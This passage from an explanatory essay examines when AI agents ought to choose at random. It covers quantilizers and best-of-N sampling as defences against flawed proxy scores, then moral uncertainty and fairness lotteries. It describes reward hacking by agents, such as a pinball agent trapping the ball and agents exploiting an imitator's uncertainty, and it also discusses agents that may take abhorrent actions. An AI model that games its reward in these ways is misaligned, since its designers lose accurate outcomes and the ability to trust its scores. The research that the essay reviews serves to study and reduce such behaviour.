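If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or copying the demonstrations, never from anything in between. Suppose the dispatchers' average hidden loss is at most 1 point. If no plan can have a hidden loss of more than 3 points, maximizing guarantees 7 points and copying the dispatchers guarantees 4.11. If hidden losses can reach 100, maximizing guarantees only −90, so the authority should copy the dispatchers. If neither losses nor gains have a limit, only copying guarantees anything.

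Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple games in which the proxy score differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey subtracted a penalty for that trick from the true score.

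He trained the quantilizers on the best-scoring part of a set of human games: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For comparison, he trained one agent to imitate all the human games and another to maximize the proxy. The maximizers got high proxy scores but poor true scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

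The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true score in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01, a setting that keeps about 38 of the human games. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the score could never be positive. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only a sample of human play and could only approximate the policy in the theorem. The experiments are good evidence against maximizing a flawed score, but weaker evidence that selecting the best-scoring human conduct improves on copying all of it.

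### Best-of-N sampling

Recent research has tested similar ideas on language models, mostly through best-of-N sampling. The model writes N responses to a request, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. No response can become more than N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so N corresponds roughly to 1/q. If the housing agent drew five plans from the dispatchers' distribution and used the best-scoring one, it would choose plan A 4.9% of the time, close to the quantilizer's 5%. With 100 draws it would choose A 63% of the time, and with 500 more than 99%.

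The same thing happens with real reward models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that raising N eventually makes results worse, because a bigger sample is more likely to include unusual responses that the reward model overrates. Accuracy on grade-school math problems rose and then fell as N grew. Their alternative weights each response by its base probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a cutoff, then draws one at random. Its results have a guaranteed minimum quality however large N gets. They also show that the exponential weights of KL-penalized training can fail to match this guarantee whatever the penalty strength.

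In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) look for a policy that gets a high score but is penalized whenever it makes a response more than M times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which draws from the top 1/M of the base distribution. To approximate it with M = 5, the software can generate 1,000 responses, keep the top 200 and return one of those at random. Generating more responses while keeping the same fraction makes the approximation more accurate without making the selection stricter, so reward hacking doesn't increase with the number of responses.

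Even so, Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where people can choose N well, because it then performs about equally well. They measure performance by win rate, which is how often a response is better than one from the original model. A slightly worse response and a disastrous one each count as one loss. Win rate may be suitable for comparing chatbot answers, but it is weak evidence of whether a policy avoids rare, severe harm, which is the main moral reason for using a quantilizer.

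A softer version of best-of-N uses softmax to choose among the sampled responses instead of always taking the top one. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy that they had deliberately made wrong for the highest-scoring responses. When the proxy was wrong for the top 5%, softmax with a well-chosen temperature got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. In a second set of experiments, they trained proxies on preference data, some of it with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these proxies were so poor that any use of them gave worse results than sampling from the original model.

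Choosing the temperature required true scores for a sample of responses. To get such scores, the housing authority would have to send an inspector to check whether the repairs had happened. The inspector might discover that plan A repairs nothing, and the authority could then delete plan A instead of adjusting its odds.

### Pessimism without a lottery

An agent can also guard against a mistaken score by being pessimistic, which means subtracting a penalty from the score of any option it has reason to doubt. It can then choose the option with the highest adjusted score instead of choosing at random.

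In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) built a penalty of this kind for best-of-N sampling. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses to grade-school math problems. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. They tested the method with up to 512 samples on grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512.

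| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, the software did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical-looking response. Yu and colleagues say Huang and colleagues' random method is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including good ones. Pessimism can also replace the KL penalty during training. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a model trained on a pessimistic reward did better without the penalty than with it.

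For the repair crew, the authority could subtract the natural logarithm of 1/D(a) from each plan's score, so that rarer plans lose more. The adjusted scores are about 5.4 for A, 6.6 for B, 7.1 for C and 1.3 for D. The agent would always choose C and incur no hidden cost, which is a better result than any policy in the earlier table achieves.

The pessimistic agent does better here because the flaw is in a rare plan. If the hidden harm of 100 were in plan C instead, the pessimistic agent would cause it every time, while the quantilizer with q = 0.2 would cause it half the time. Carey objects more generally that, when there is a continuous range of actions, an agent that takes the single best combination of score and similarity to people can cause unlimited expected harm, because all the hidden harm might be in the action it chooses. Pessimism can still be better when the agent's designers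 have good evidence about where a score is unreliable.

### Where the guarantee stops

The quantilizer's expected harm can be up to 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the guarantee is weaker when the base is more harmful. If dispatchers routinely neglect one building, neglect will look normal in their records, and the quantilizer can neglect that building up to 1/q times as often. Sometimes the limit is too high to be useful. If plans A, B and C all closed tickets without repairs, the dispatchers' expected hidden cost would be 50 and the theorem's limit would be 250, but the quantilizer's actual cost would be 100, the same as the maximizer's.

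A more technical problem arises when the base is a model of what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a program that imitates trusted humans. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would in fact never take. An agent seeking a high score can exploit that uncertainty. Suppose the dispatchers would never shut off a building's water to stop complaints about leaks, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.1%. If shutting off the water has the top score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it 10% of the time.

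Cohen and colleagues prove that, for the imitators they study, a policy can get close to the maximum score while staying close to the base by their measure, even if the humans being imitated would never behave that way. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. When they trained a language model with an existing model as the base, its behavior fit the theory, and the results were bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In the water example, the agent would call a dispatcher.

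The theorem also assumes that an action does the same hidden harm whether the agent or a person takes it. A dispatcher who falsely closes a ticket may get a phone call from an angry tenant and send the crew after all. If the agent's false closures don't lead to a phone call, the same entry in the records does more harm. Decisions that are harmless separately can also do harm in combination, and a limit on each decision doesn't control that harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) addresses a related weakness by penalizing differences in the situations that a policy leads to as well as in its actions. In four realistic settings, this reduced reward hacking more than the usual penalty did.

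Finally, the theorem limits the expected harm, but the actual harm can be much greater. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 has an expected harm of 5 points, yet one time in twenty it leaves the tenants without a repair, and the harm is then the full 100 points. If plan A caused a gas explosion instead, the explosion would be less likely with a quantilizer than with a maximizer, but just as severe.

### Chance or ordinary conduct?

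A quantilizer chooses at random and stays close to what people ordinarily do. We can remove each feature in turn to see which one protects the tenants.

An agent that ignores the dispatchers and draws evenly among A, B and C has an expected hidden cost of 33, and plain softmax has an expected hidden cost of 66.5. An agent that always chooses C, the most common of the three good-scoring plans, doesn't choose randomly and has no hidden cost in this example. The railroad switches also show that random choice alone doesn't make an agent safe. A quantilizer that starts from equal odds on the four settings and keeps the top half would make the trains collide half the time. If it started instead from the choices of human signal operators who cause a collision once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause a collision at most once in 10,000 decisions.

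Most of the protection therefore comes from the base distribution. People have tried ordinary actions before, and others have had a chance to notice any harm and complain. Random choice adds some protection against a flaw in whichever action the agent would otherwise always take. It helps most when the agent has many possible actions, each of them rare, and nobody knows which ones are scored wrongly.

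Staying close to ordinary conduct isn't a complete defense either. A dispatcher who closed tickets without repairs five times as often as her colleagues would be in trouble, and the theorem allows a quantilizer with q = 0.2 to do the same. The authority can defend the risk only for flaws it has looked for and failed to find. It should check the dispatchers' records for harmful habits before building on them, and remove plan A as soon as anyone discovers what it does. Then it should use the largest q that still improves on the dispatchers enough to justify the extra risk.

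## Should an agent draw lots when no option is better or moral views conflict?

A quantilizer draws at random because its score may be wrong. But some decisions are hard to settle even when nobody doubts the scores or the facts. Suppose tree roots are cracking the drains under a courtyard at one of the housing authority's buildings. The crew can cut the tree down or save it by rerouting the drain, which costs more. The same tenants get working drains either way, and the staff know exactly what each plan costs, but they may still conclude that neither plan is better.

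### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check whether an apparent tie like this one is real. Suppose a contractor takes $100 off the price of cutting down the tree. If the two plans had been exactly equal, the discount would make cutting the better one. If the staff are still torn, the plans weren't equal to begin with. Many philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal either.

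Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, he could have remained torn. A slightly larger contribution wouldn't have settled the matter. A choice between vacations in Lisbon and Barcelona can have the same structure with much less at stake. Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings and Lisbon is cheaper, and the traveler may be just as undecided if Lisbon gets slightly cheaper still.

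A minority of philosophers think that one option in such cases is better and people just can't tell which. Ruth Chang (2017) replies in *Hard Choices* with the example of a diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie. The diner is the authority on which tastes better to her right now. She may find that neither does, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie, and it is hard to say what she is ignorant of. This reply is weaker in the courtyard case, because the staff could be mistaken about how much the tree matters to the tenants.

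### What a single score leaves out

Wang argues that agents designed as optimizers can't recognize incommensurable options. Suppose the housing agent gives cutting the tree 9 points for cost and 3 for the garden, and gives rerouting the drain 4 and 8. With equal weights, both plans average 6 and the agent registers a tie. If the discount raises cutting's cost score to 9.5, its average becomes 6.25, and a maximizer will cut the tree every time. A single score can rank two plans or rate them equal, but it can't represent the staff's continuing indecision. Ullmann-Margalit (2007) made a similar point in *Difficult Choices* about rational choice theory, in which a choice can be hard to calculate but never hard in principle.

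Some agents keep the scores separate and list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. Both drainage plans would be on that list, but so would many pairs that aren't hard to choose between, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake. The odds in a stochastic policy don't show that options are incommensurable either, because a 50–50 split can come just as easily from a tie or from uncertainty.

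A language model can call a choice hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is predicting text about a decision-maker rather than weighing objectives of its own, and that no study has shown it can tell incommensurability from a tie or from uncertainty. The authority only needs an agent that asks for help in the right cases, and it can test for this without settling what goes on inside the model.

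Wang also sketches a remedy in which the agent has several scorers with different but permissible weights and acts only when they all rank the same option first. Suppose one scorer puts 60% of the weight on cost and another puts 60% on the garden. The first rates cutting 6.6 and rerouting 5.6, while the second rates them 5.4 and 6.4, so the agent flags the choice as hard. The discount raises the second scorer's rating of cutting only to 5.6, still below rerouting's 6.4. Cutting's cost score would have to rise above 11.5 before both scorers ranked it first. Wang hasn't built such a system, and someone would have to decide which weights are permissible, but the sketch suggests that the problem lies in the usual design rather than in machines as such.

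Even if an agent recognized a hard choice, it couldn't resolve it in Wang's sense, which is to come to prefer one option through deliberation. People do this by rethinking their priorities, but no known technology lets an agent revise its own objectives in a comparable way. The agent must therefore either hand the choice to a person or pick an option arbitrarily. Wang is wary of removing this limit because an agent that could rewrite its goals might adopt goals that people don't share.

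### Picking, choosing and committing

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Choosing is taking an option because one prefers it, while picking is taking one without any preference between the options. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of someone who is offered a bowl of identical candies and may take only one. The person has a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one, so they pick.

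Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, separates picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. An agent that takes the first plan on its list is picking, while one that draws a random number is running a lottery. The difference matters when similar cases recur. If the authority has fifty courtyards with the same problem and the agent always picks "cut" because it comes before "reroute" on the list, all fifty trees will be lost, even though nobody decided that trees matter less than money. Tossing a coin for each courtyard would save about half the trees, but nobody would have decided on that outcome either.

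Unlike picking between equal options, picking repeatedly between incommensurable ones can also lead to a worse version of the option the agent started with. Suppose the authority has the discounted contract to cut the tree. An agent that prefers neither this nor rerouting tosses a coin and switches to rerouting. A week later the discount has expired, and the agent tosses again between rerouting and cutting at full price. If it switches again, the authority ends up paying $100 more for what it had at the start. Each toss seemed harmless at the time. An agent that picks should therefore stick with the result unless something relevant changes.

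Chang thinks picking arbitrarily is the wrong response to a hard choice. She describes the options in such a choice as "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal. A rational person may pick between equal options, but when options are on a par, she can commit herself to one of them, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Sartre's student could commit himself to caring for his mother and thereby have most reason to stay.

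Chang contrasts committing to an option with drifting into it. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a report of a talk she gave at Oxford, Harry remains on a par with Tom or Dick if a person drifts into a relationship with him, but becomes the best partner for her if she commits to him. Chang holds that a machine may predict which commitment a person would make but can't make it for her.

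Chang concludes in *Human in the Loop!* that a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain or can't compare its options at all, but that tossing one is "never intrinsically permissible" in a hard choice. By "intrinsically" she means that the way the options compare never justifies the toss, which leaves open whether an outside reason, such as a lack of time, could justify it.

Wang disagrees about the vacation and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. That seems right, since the traveler can enjoy either city without committing herself to what it stands for. Sartre's student has more to lose. If he went to war because of a coin toss, the toss wouldn't give him a reason to stay there when he began to think of his mother.

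### When to hand the choice back

Chang wants machines to stop and wait for human input when they face a hard choice. Wang points out that this would defeat the purpose of some agents. On a single trip, a self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous.

People can sometimes settle such choices in advance. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel to reach patients. Wider sharing gives sicker patients more equal access across the country but adds travel time and risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules and showed which ones no other rule beat on every measure. They left the choice among those to policymakers. Once a rule is chosen, software can rank the patients for each liver in moments. A carmaker or a housing authority could do the same. The people responsible would choose a rule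 once, in public and with time to think, and the agent wouldn't need to interrupt anyone or toss a coin.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that people should always want to take these decisions back from machines. He argues that autonomous machines can be useful because they leave nobody fully responsible for a tragic choice. This is a reason to spare a nurse from choosing between two patients alone at night, but a weaker reason to let an institution avoid saying what it values.

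The stakes alone don't determine whether an agent may pick arbitrarily. It can do so between two appointment times for an urgent repair if both are equally good. The choice of the courtyard tree matters less, but it involves a view about what kind of place the building should be. The tenants will live with the result and there is time to ask them, so the agent should ask.

### Kidneys and coin flips

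An agent might try to use people's past decisions to learn which choices they find hard. Wang warns that records of those decisions are ambiguous. They can show that a traveler booked Lisbon, but not whether she preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or talked herself into it.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, measured how much such ambiguity can matter. They asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and told them the other would probably die within a year. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in all 15 questions. Another group of 62 saw the same questions but could also answer "flip a coin".

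The group that had to choose gave the more popular patient 751 votes (83%) and the other patient 149. The group that could flip a coin cast 581 votes for the popular patient and 74 for the other, and asked for a coin flip 275 times (30% of its answers). If the people who asked for a flip had been indifferent, splitting their answers evenly between the patients should reproduce the 83%, but it gives 77%. Leaving their answers out gives 89%. McElfresh and colleagues found that neither figure was consistent with the forced votes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who asked for a flip would have chosen the popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, so many of them leaned one way but still preferred not to decide.

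In one question, people who had to choose between two patients voted 54 to 6. When people could also flip a coin, 35 of 62 did so, 22 chose the patient who had won the forced vote and 5 chose the other. A system trained on the forced votes would learn that people favor the winning patient nine to one, although most people who were offered a coin flip chose it. McElfresh and colleagues similarly report that when two patients differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week, people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could.

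In a larger study, each person in two groups of 132 made 40 comparisons. The researchers tested several explanations for the coin flips, using the 106 people who had asked for at least one. The best explanation for 27% of them was that they flipped when the patients seemed about equally deserving. For 21%, it was that they flipped when both patients seemed highly deserving, and for 10%, when one seemed much more deserving than the other. A neural network, which offers no explanation, best predicted the choices of another 28%. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people sometimes flip a coin to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps responsibility for it.

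These results are good evidence that forcing people to name a patient hides some of what they think. They are weaker evidence that people want a machine to draw lots, because the coin was the only alternative to naming a patient. Participants could not ask for a doctor to decide or for more information. Some may also have chosen the coin because they thought it was the fair way to treat two people in need, which is a separate reason for a lottery.

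### Drawing a moral theory

The staff who are torn over the tree may agree completely about what matters. In other cases, people disagree about morality itself, or one person is unsure which moral theory is right. A manager might be 60% confident that the crew should help as many tenants as possible and 40% confident that it should help the worst-off first. These percentages are her credences, or degrees of belief.

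She could multiply each theory's scores by her credence in it and add them up, but this works only if the theories use the same scale. There is no obvious common unit for comparing a tenant helped with a promise broken, and multiplying one theory's scores by a thousand would let it win every time. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) therefore look for voting rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever scale it uses.

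One such rule is the random dictator. The agent draws one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, and does whatever the theory ranks highest. The manager's agent would help the greatest number 60% of the time and the worst-off 40% of the time. The rule uses only each theory's top-ranked option, so it avoids the problem of scales.

The random dictator rule can also miss an obvious compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine one theory that rates three actions 0, 99 and 100, and another that rates them 100, 99 and 0. If the agent gives the theories equal credence, the rule picks the first action half the time and the third half the time, which averages 50 under either theory. Both theories rate the middle action 99, but the rule never selects it because neither theory ranks it first.

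A rule without chance can find the compromise. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's simulations, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, here five. The agent can push a large man into its path, divert it toward two other people or do nothing. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed and rates these options −1, −2 and −5. A deontological theory objects only to harm that the agent causes, most of all to pushing the man, and rates them −4, −1 and 0. Their method, called variance voting, rescales each theory's ratings to have the same average and spread, and then adds them in proportion to credence. For this single decision, with equal credences, the results are:

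| Option | Utilitarian | Deontological | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Variance voting diverts the trolley, while the random dictator pushes the man half the time and does nothing the other half. But variance voting can be swayed by an option that neither theory favors. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a disastrous option of this kind to a simpler trolley problem, the addition changed the spread of the ratings and often changed which of the other options won.

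Their main objection to random voting concerns rare, extreme views. Suppose 99.9% of the credence goes to theories that strongly condemn shutting down the Internet forever, and 0.1% goes to a theory that opposes all technology and favors the shutdown. Any random rule that weights theories in proportion to their credence leaves some chance of a shutdown. If the agent draws again at every step, it will almost certainly shut down the Internet eventually.

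Ecoffet and Lehman suggest drawing once, before deployment, to choose a whole policy instead of a single action. This would prevent an agent from starting a job under one theory and abandoning it halfway under another. They doubt it would work in practice, because different teams would deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and every change in the credences would seem to require a new draw. Even a single draw leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of an agent whose settled policy is to shut down the Internet, and no authority should accept that chance to give a theory its share of influence.

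### Choosing the policy with the fewest objections

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) considers only deterministic policies, partly for simplicity and partly because, "arguably, randomness is not acceptable in ethical decision making". The paper doesn't defend that claim, but its method shows how an agent can decide without a lottery.

The agent imagines looking back on each policy from every outcome the policy might lead to. There is an objection under a moral theory if another policy could have led to something better by that theory's standard and also had better prospects beforehand. For example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. Making the beauty product is open to the objection that the research could have saved lives. If the company chooses the research and it fails, there is no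 objection, because the research had better prospects beforehand. For each policy, the agent multiplies the number of objections in each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the policy with the lowest total.

Kolker and colleagues tested this on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla, who may need it herself. When Carla's interests took priority over Hal's, the planner chose a policy that put her at no risk. When their interests counted equally, it chose one that put her at some risk, with a total of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raised the lowest possible total to 0.237, but the planner still chose to steal.

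At first, the method handles the Internet shutdown better than a random dictator does. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, the two main theories disagree about which of two other actions, A and B, is better. If the theory that is hostile to technology is indifferent between A and B, each gets two objections and the shutdown gets four, so the planner rejects the shutdown. But the planner counts objections without measuring how serious they are. If someone divides the hostile theory into four slightly different versions and ranks them all equally with the main theories, A and B get five objections each and the shutdown still gets four. The planner would then shut down the Internet every time, which is worse than a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. If the people who approve the theories notice this problem, they can prevent it by ranking the hostile versions lower.

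So choosing with or without a draw doesn't protect people from an option that is abhorrent on nearly every moral view. As with a quantilizer, the authority has to remove such options first, even though this denies some theories their proportional influence. That loss is small because theories can't be treated unfairly, though the staff who hold them can. If two groups of staff disagree about which tolerable plan to follow and can't find a compromise, they may reasonably agree to settle it with a single draw, but they should make that agreement themselves before the agent starts work.

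## When does fairness between people call for a lottery?

Suppose the boilers in Ana's and Ben's apartments fail on the same night. Ana and Ben need heat equally, but the crew can reach only one of them before morning. The staff trust the scores, know the facts and agree about what matters, so neither doubt nor disagreement gives them a reason to draw lots. Many people would still say the authority should toss a coin.

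The averaging argument can't explain why. If helping Ana is worth 10 and helping Ben is worth 10, a toss between them is also worth 10, so the authority might as well help Ana without a toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this conclusion in 1967. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Diamond thought the toss was better than either direct choice because it was fair. The philosopher John Broome took up the problem in *Selecting people randomly* (1984), arguing that a utilitarian approach, which looks only at the total benefit, is inadequate for deciding when fairness requires a random choice.

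### Claims and surrogate satisfaction

A claim, in Broome's sense, is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person. Ana has a claim to heat because the authority owes it to her as a tenant. If the crew could park more easily at her building, that would also be a reason to choose her, but not a claim. Claims can come from need, merit, rights or a debt of gratitude, though need alone doesn't always create one. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbor she has helped before, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

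Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. This requirement only compares people with each other, so the authority would be perfectly fair to Ana and Ben if it heated neither apartment. That would obviously be wrong, and Broome recognizes a separate requirement to satisfy claims. Here, the value of heating one apartment outweighs the unfairness of heating only one. In other cases, fairness can outweigh the value of satisfying a claim. Piller imagines siblings who want different Sunday outings and would each rather stay home than see the other win a draw. On Broome's theory, they are right that staying home is fairer.

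Once the authority has decided to send the crew, it can't treat Ana and Ben equally in every respect. A coin toss gives them equal chances but unequal heat, while sending the crew straight to Ana makes both unequal. The toss is therefore fairer than a direct choice, though not completely fair. In a 1990 essay, Broome described the chance each person receives as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

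### What is a chance worth?

A chance of getting food doesn't feed a hungry person, as the title of Wasserman's *Let them Eat Chances* (1996) suggests. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance*, builds on this worry to question whether anyone is morally required to hold a lottery when two people have equal claims to be rescued. He argues that the best arguments for such a duty fail, but doesn't try to prove that there is no duty. He allows that a lottery may be a convenient way to decide.

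In one of Henning's examples, several hungry people need a single can of food. One procedure gives everyone a can opener and then gives one person the can. Another gives one person both the can and an opener. Under the first procedure, it would be foolish to refuse an opener. But nobody has a reason to prefer that procedure, because an opener is useless to anyone who doesn't get the can. Henning thinks chances are like the openers, since they matter only for what they might lead to.

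Henning supports this with an example. Suppose Ana learns that the authority will either toss a coin or help the person whose name is already on a slip of paper. She has no idea whose name it is, so she puts her prospects at 50% either way. If a chance were a good in its own right, the toss would offer her a 50% prospect of heat plus the value of having a chance. Henning calls adding that value double counting. If she cared only about getting heat and came to think the slip was 51% likely to have her name on it, she should prefer the slip.

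Piller replies that Henning has misread Broome. Broome's argument assumes only that deciding people's odds is one way of treating them, so that equal odds are equal treatment in that respect. It doesn't require a chance to be a benefit that stands in for heat. This reply answers the charge of double counting, but it doesn't prove that equal odds matter, and someone who cares only about who ends up warm can still reject the assumption.

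A lottery, such as a coin toss, can also keep the chooser's preferences out of the decision. If a dispatcher wrote Ben's name on the slip of paper because he likes Ben, Ana has a complaint about how he chose, even though, given her evidence, she had a 50% chance of being picked.

### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone (2010) argues in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that every good case for a lottery depends on this "sanitizing effect", which keeps all reasons, good or bad, out of the decision. In *The Luck of the Draw*, he therefore recommends lotteries when the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones. Ana and Ben have equal claims, so a lottery between them excludes no good reasons. Henning lists Stone, Wasserman and George Sher among the philosophers who think a lottery is required in cases like this.

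Henning replies that other methods also exclude bad reasons. The authority could choose a random date and help whichever tenant has the next birthday. If Ana's birthday is a week before Ben's, she has about a 98% chance of winning, but nobody would suspect the authority of thinking that her birthday makes her more deserving of heat. He thinks a rescuer may even pick someone because of a bright shirt, as long as the shirt merely triggers the choice and the rescuer doesn't treat it as a sign of worth.

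A rescuer might be prejudiced without knowing it, and tossing a coin would keep that prejudice from determining the choice. Henning answers that the prejudice would probably take effect earlier, when the rescuer compares people's needs. A sexist dispatcher is likely to rate Ana's need below Ben's and so never toss the coin. If people can't trust themselves to choose fairly between equal claims, they can't trust themselves to recognize equal claims either, and would have to draw lots for everything.

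This reply is strong in the case of a stranger in a lifeboat, who makes one decision and has no time. It is weaker for a housing authority, which can have one group of staff assess claims under published rules and then hold a draw so that nobody chooses between tied households. The draw can be worth holding even if it doesn't remove every source of prejudice.

Public bodies may also have to show that they are impartial. Henning accepts this, but he thinks separate draws are the wrong way to do it. Suppose the authority wants to avoid favoring men over women. In ten separate coin tosses between a man and a woman, there is a 5.5% chance that men win at least eight. Henning would instead write down two alternating sequences, one starting with a woman and the other with a man, and toss a single coin to choose between them. Everyone then has an equal chance beforehand, and women and men win equally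 often. The method works only for differences that the authority has thought to balance. Tenants could also work out the sequence after a few decisions and time their requests to fit it.

It is also unclear whether a lottery is fair if it only appears to give equal chances. Wasserman begins with the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, where birth dates came out in clusters, apparently because officials had mixed the lots poorly. Nobody suspected the officials of trying to favor anyone. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, holds that fair treatment can be seen only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good. This suggests that honest officials could have treated everyone fairly despite the bad mixing. Henning points out that many people would still think the losers had a complaint.

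A computer's draw raises the same problem, because the seed fixes Ana's objective chance at either 100% or 0%. Such a draw need not be unfair, and the authority can reasonably use one if nobody who sets the seed or the order of names knows which household the combination will favor.

### Ties the staff never see

Software can also pick between people without anyone noticing. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. The organizers use a program to find the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, point out that the usual programs return only one set, so a quirk of the search can determine which patients are left out. They propose a lottery over the best sets, with odds that make individual patients' chances as fair as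 possible.

When the tied sets allow the same number of transplants, this lottery does not reduce that number. The decision is harder when the sets differ in size. In one of their examples, patient 2 can take part in either a two-way swap with patient 1 or a three-way swap with patients 3 and 4. Let x be the probability that the lottery selects the three-way swap. Patient 1 then has a 1 − x chance of a transplant, patient 2 is certain of one, and patients 3 and 4 each have a chance of x. The expected number of transplants is 2 + x.

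| Aim | x | Patient 1's chance | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Largest product of the four chances | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| Best chance for the worst-off patient | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

Chang and colleagues prove that if swaps involve at most three pairs of patients and donors, a program can include any patient who belongs to some possible swap and lose at most three transplants from the maximum. In tests on simulated and real data, they found that small losses in transplants allowed significant improvements in fairness. When they simulated an exchange that runs repeatedly, optimizing for fairness shortened waiting times, but simply shuffling the patients before each run did about as well.

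An exchange should at least shuffle its patients, since this loses no transplants and stops an accident of data entry from deciding who gets a kidney. Giving up half a transplant on average so that patient 1 has a chance is much more controversial. In Broome's terms, the gain in fairness would have to outweigh that loss of benefit.

Organizations can also remove ties by adding more criteria. Thornton, for example, has proposed that when two patients have equal medical need and have waited equally long for a liver, personal responsibility should decide between them. Jølstad and Gustavsson object in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* that if responsibility is relevant, it should count from the start, perhaps with a small weight, and not only in a tie. If it is too unimportant for that, they argue, it is unlikely to outweigh the reasons for a lottery.

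They also note that ties become rarer as an organization measures claims more finely. If the housing authority labels repairs only "urgent" or "routine", it will have many ties. If it scores need to the nearest hundredth, it will have almost none, and a difference of 0.01 will determine who gets heat. A theory of fairness therefore has to cover claims that are nearly equal.

### When one claim is stronger

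Broome thinks it implausible that someone whose claim equals another person's should have a 50% chance, while someone whose claim is very slightly weaker should have none. He suggests a weighted lottery, in which each person's odds are proportional to the strength of their claim.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One would have a 0.51 probability of surviving with it and the other 0.49, and these probabilities measure the strength of their claims. The weighted lottery gives them chances of 51% and 49%. If the claims are c and 1 − c, the probability that the kidney saves whoever receives it is:

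c × c + (1 − c) × (1 − c)

If two claims have strengths of 0.51 and 0.49, and each claim's chance of winning equals its strength, the expected strength of the winning claim is 0.5002, compared with 0.51 if the stronger claim always wins. The table also shows two pairs of claims that are less equal in strength.

| Claims | Survival if the stronger claim always wins | Survival with a weighted lottery | Survival if the weaker claim wins |
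|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 51% | 50.02% | 49% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99% | 98.02% | 1% |

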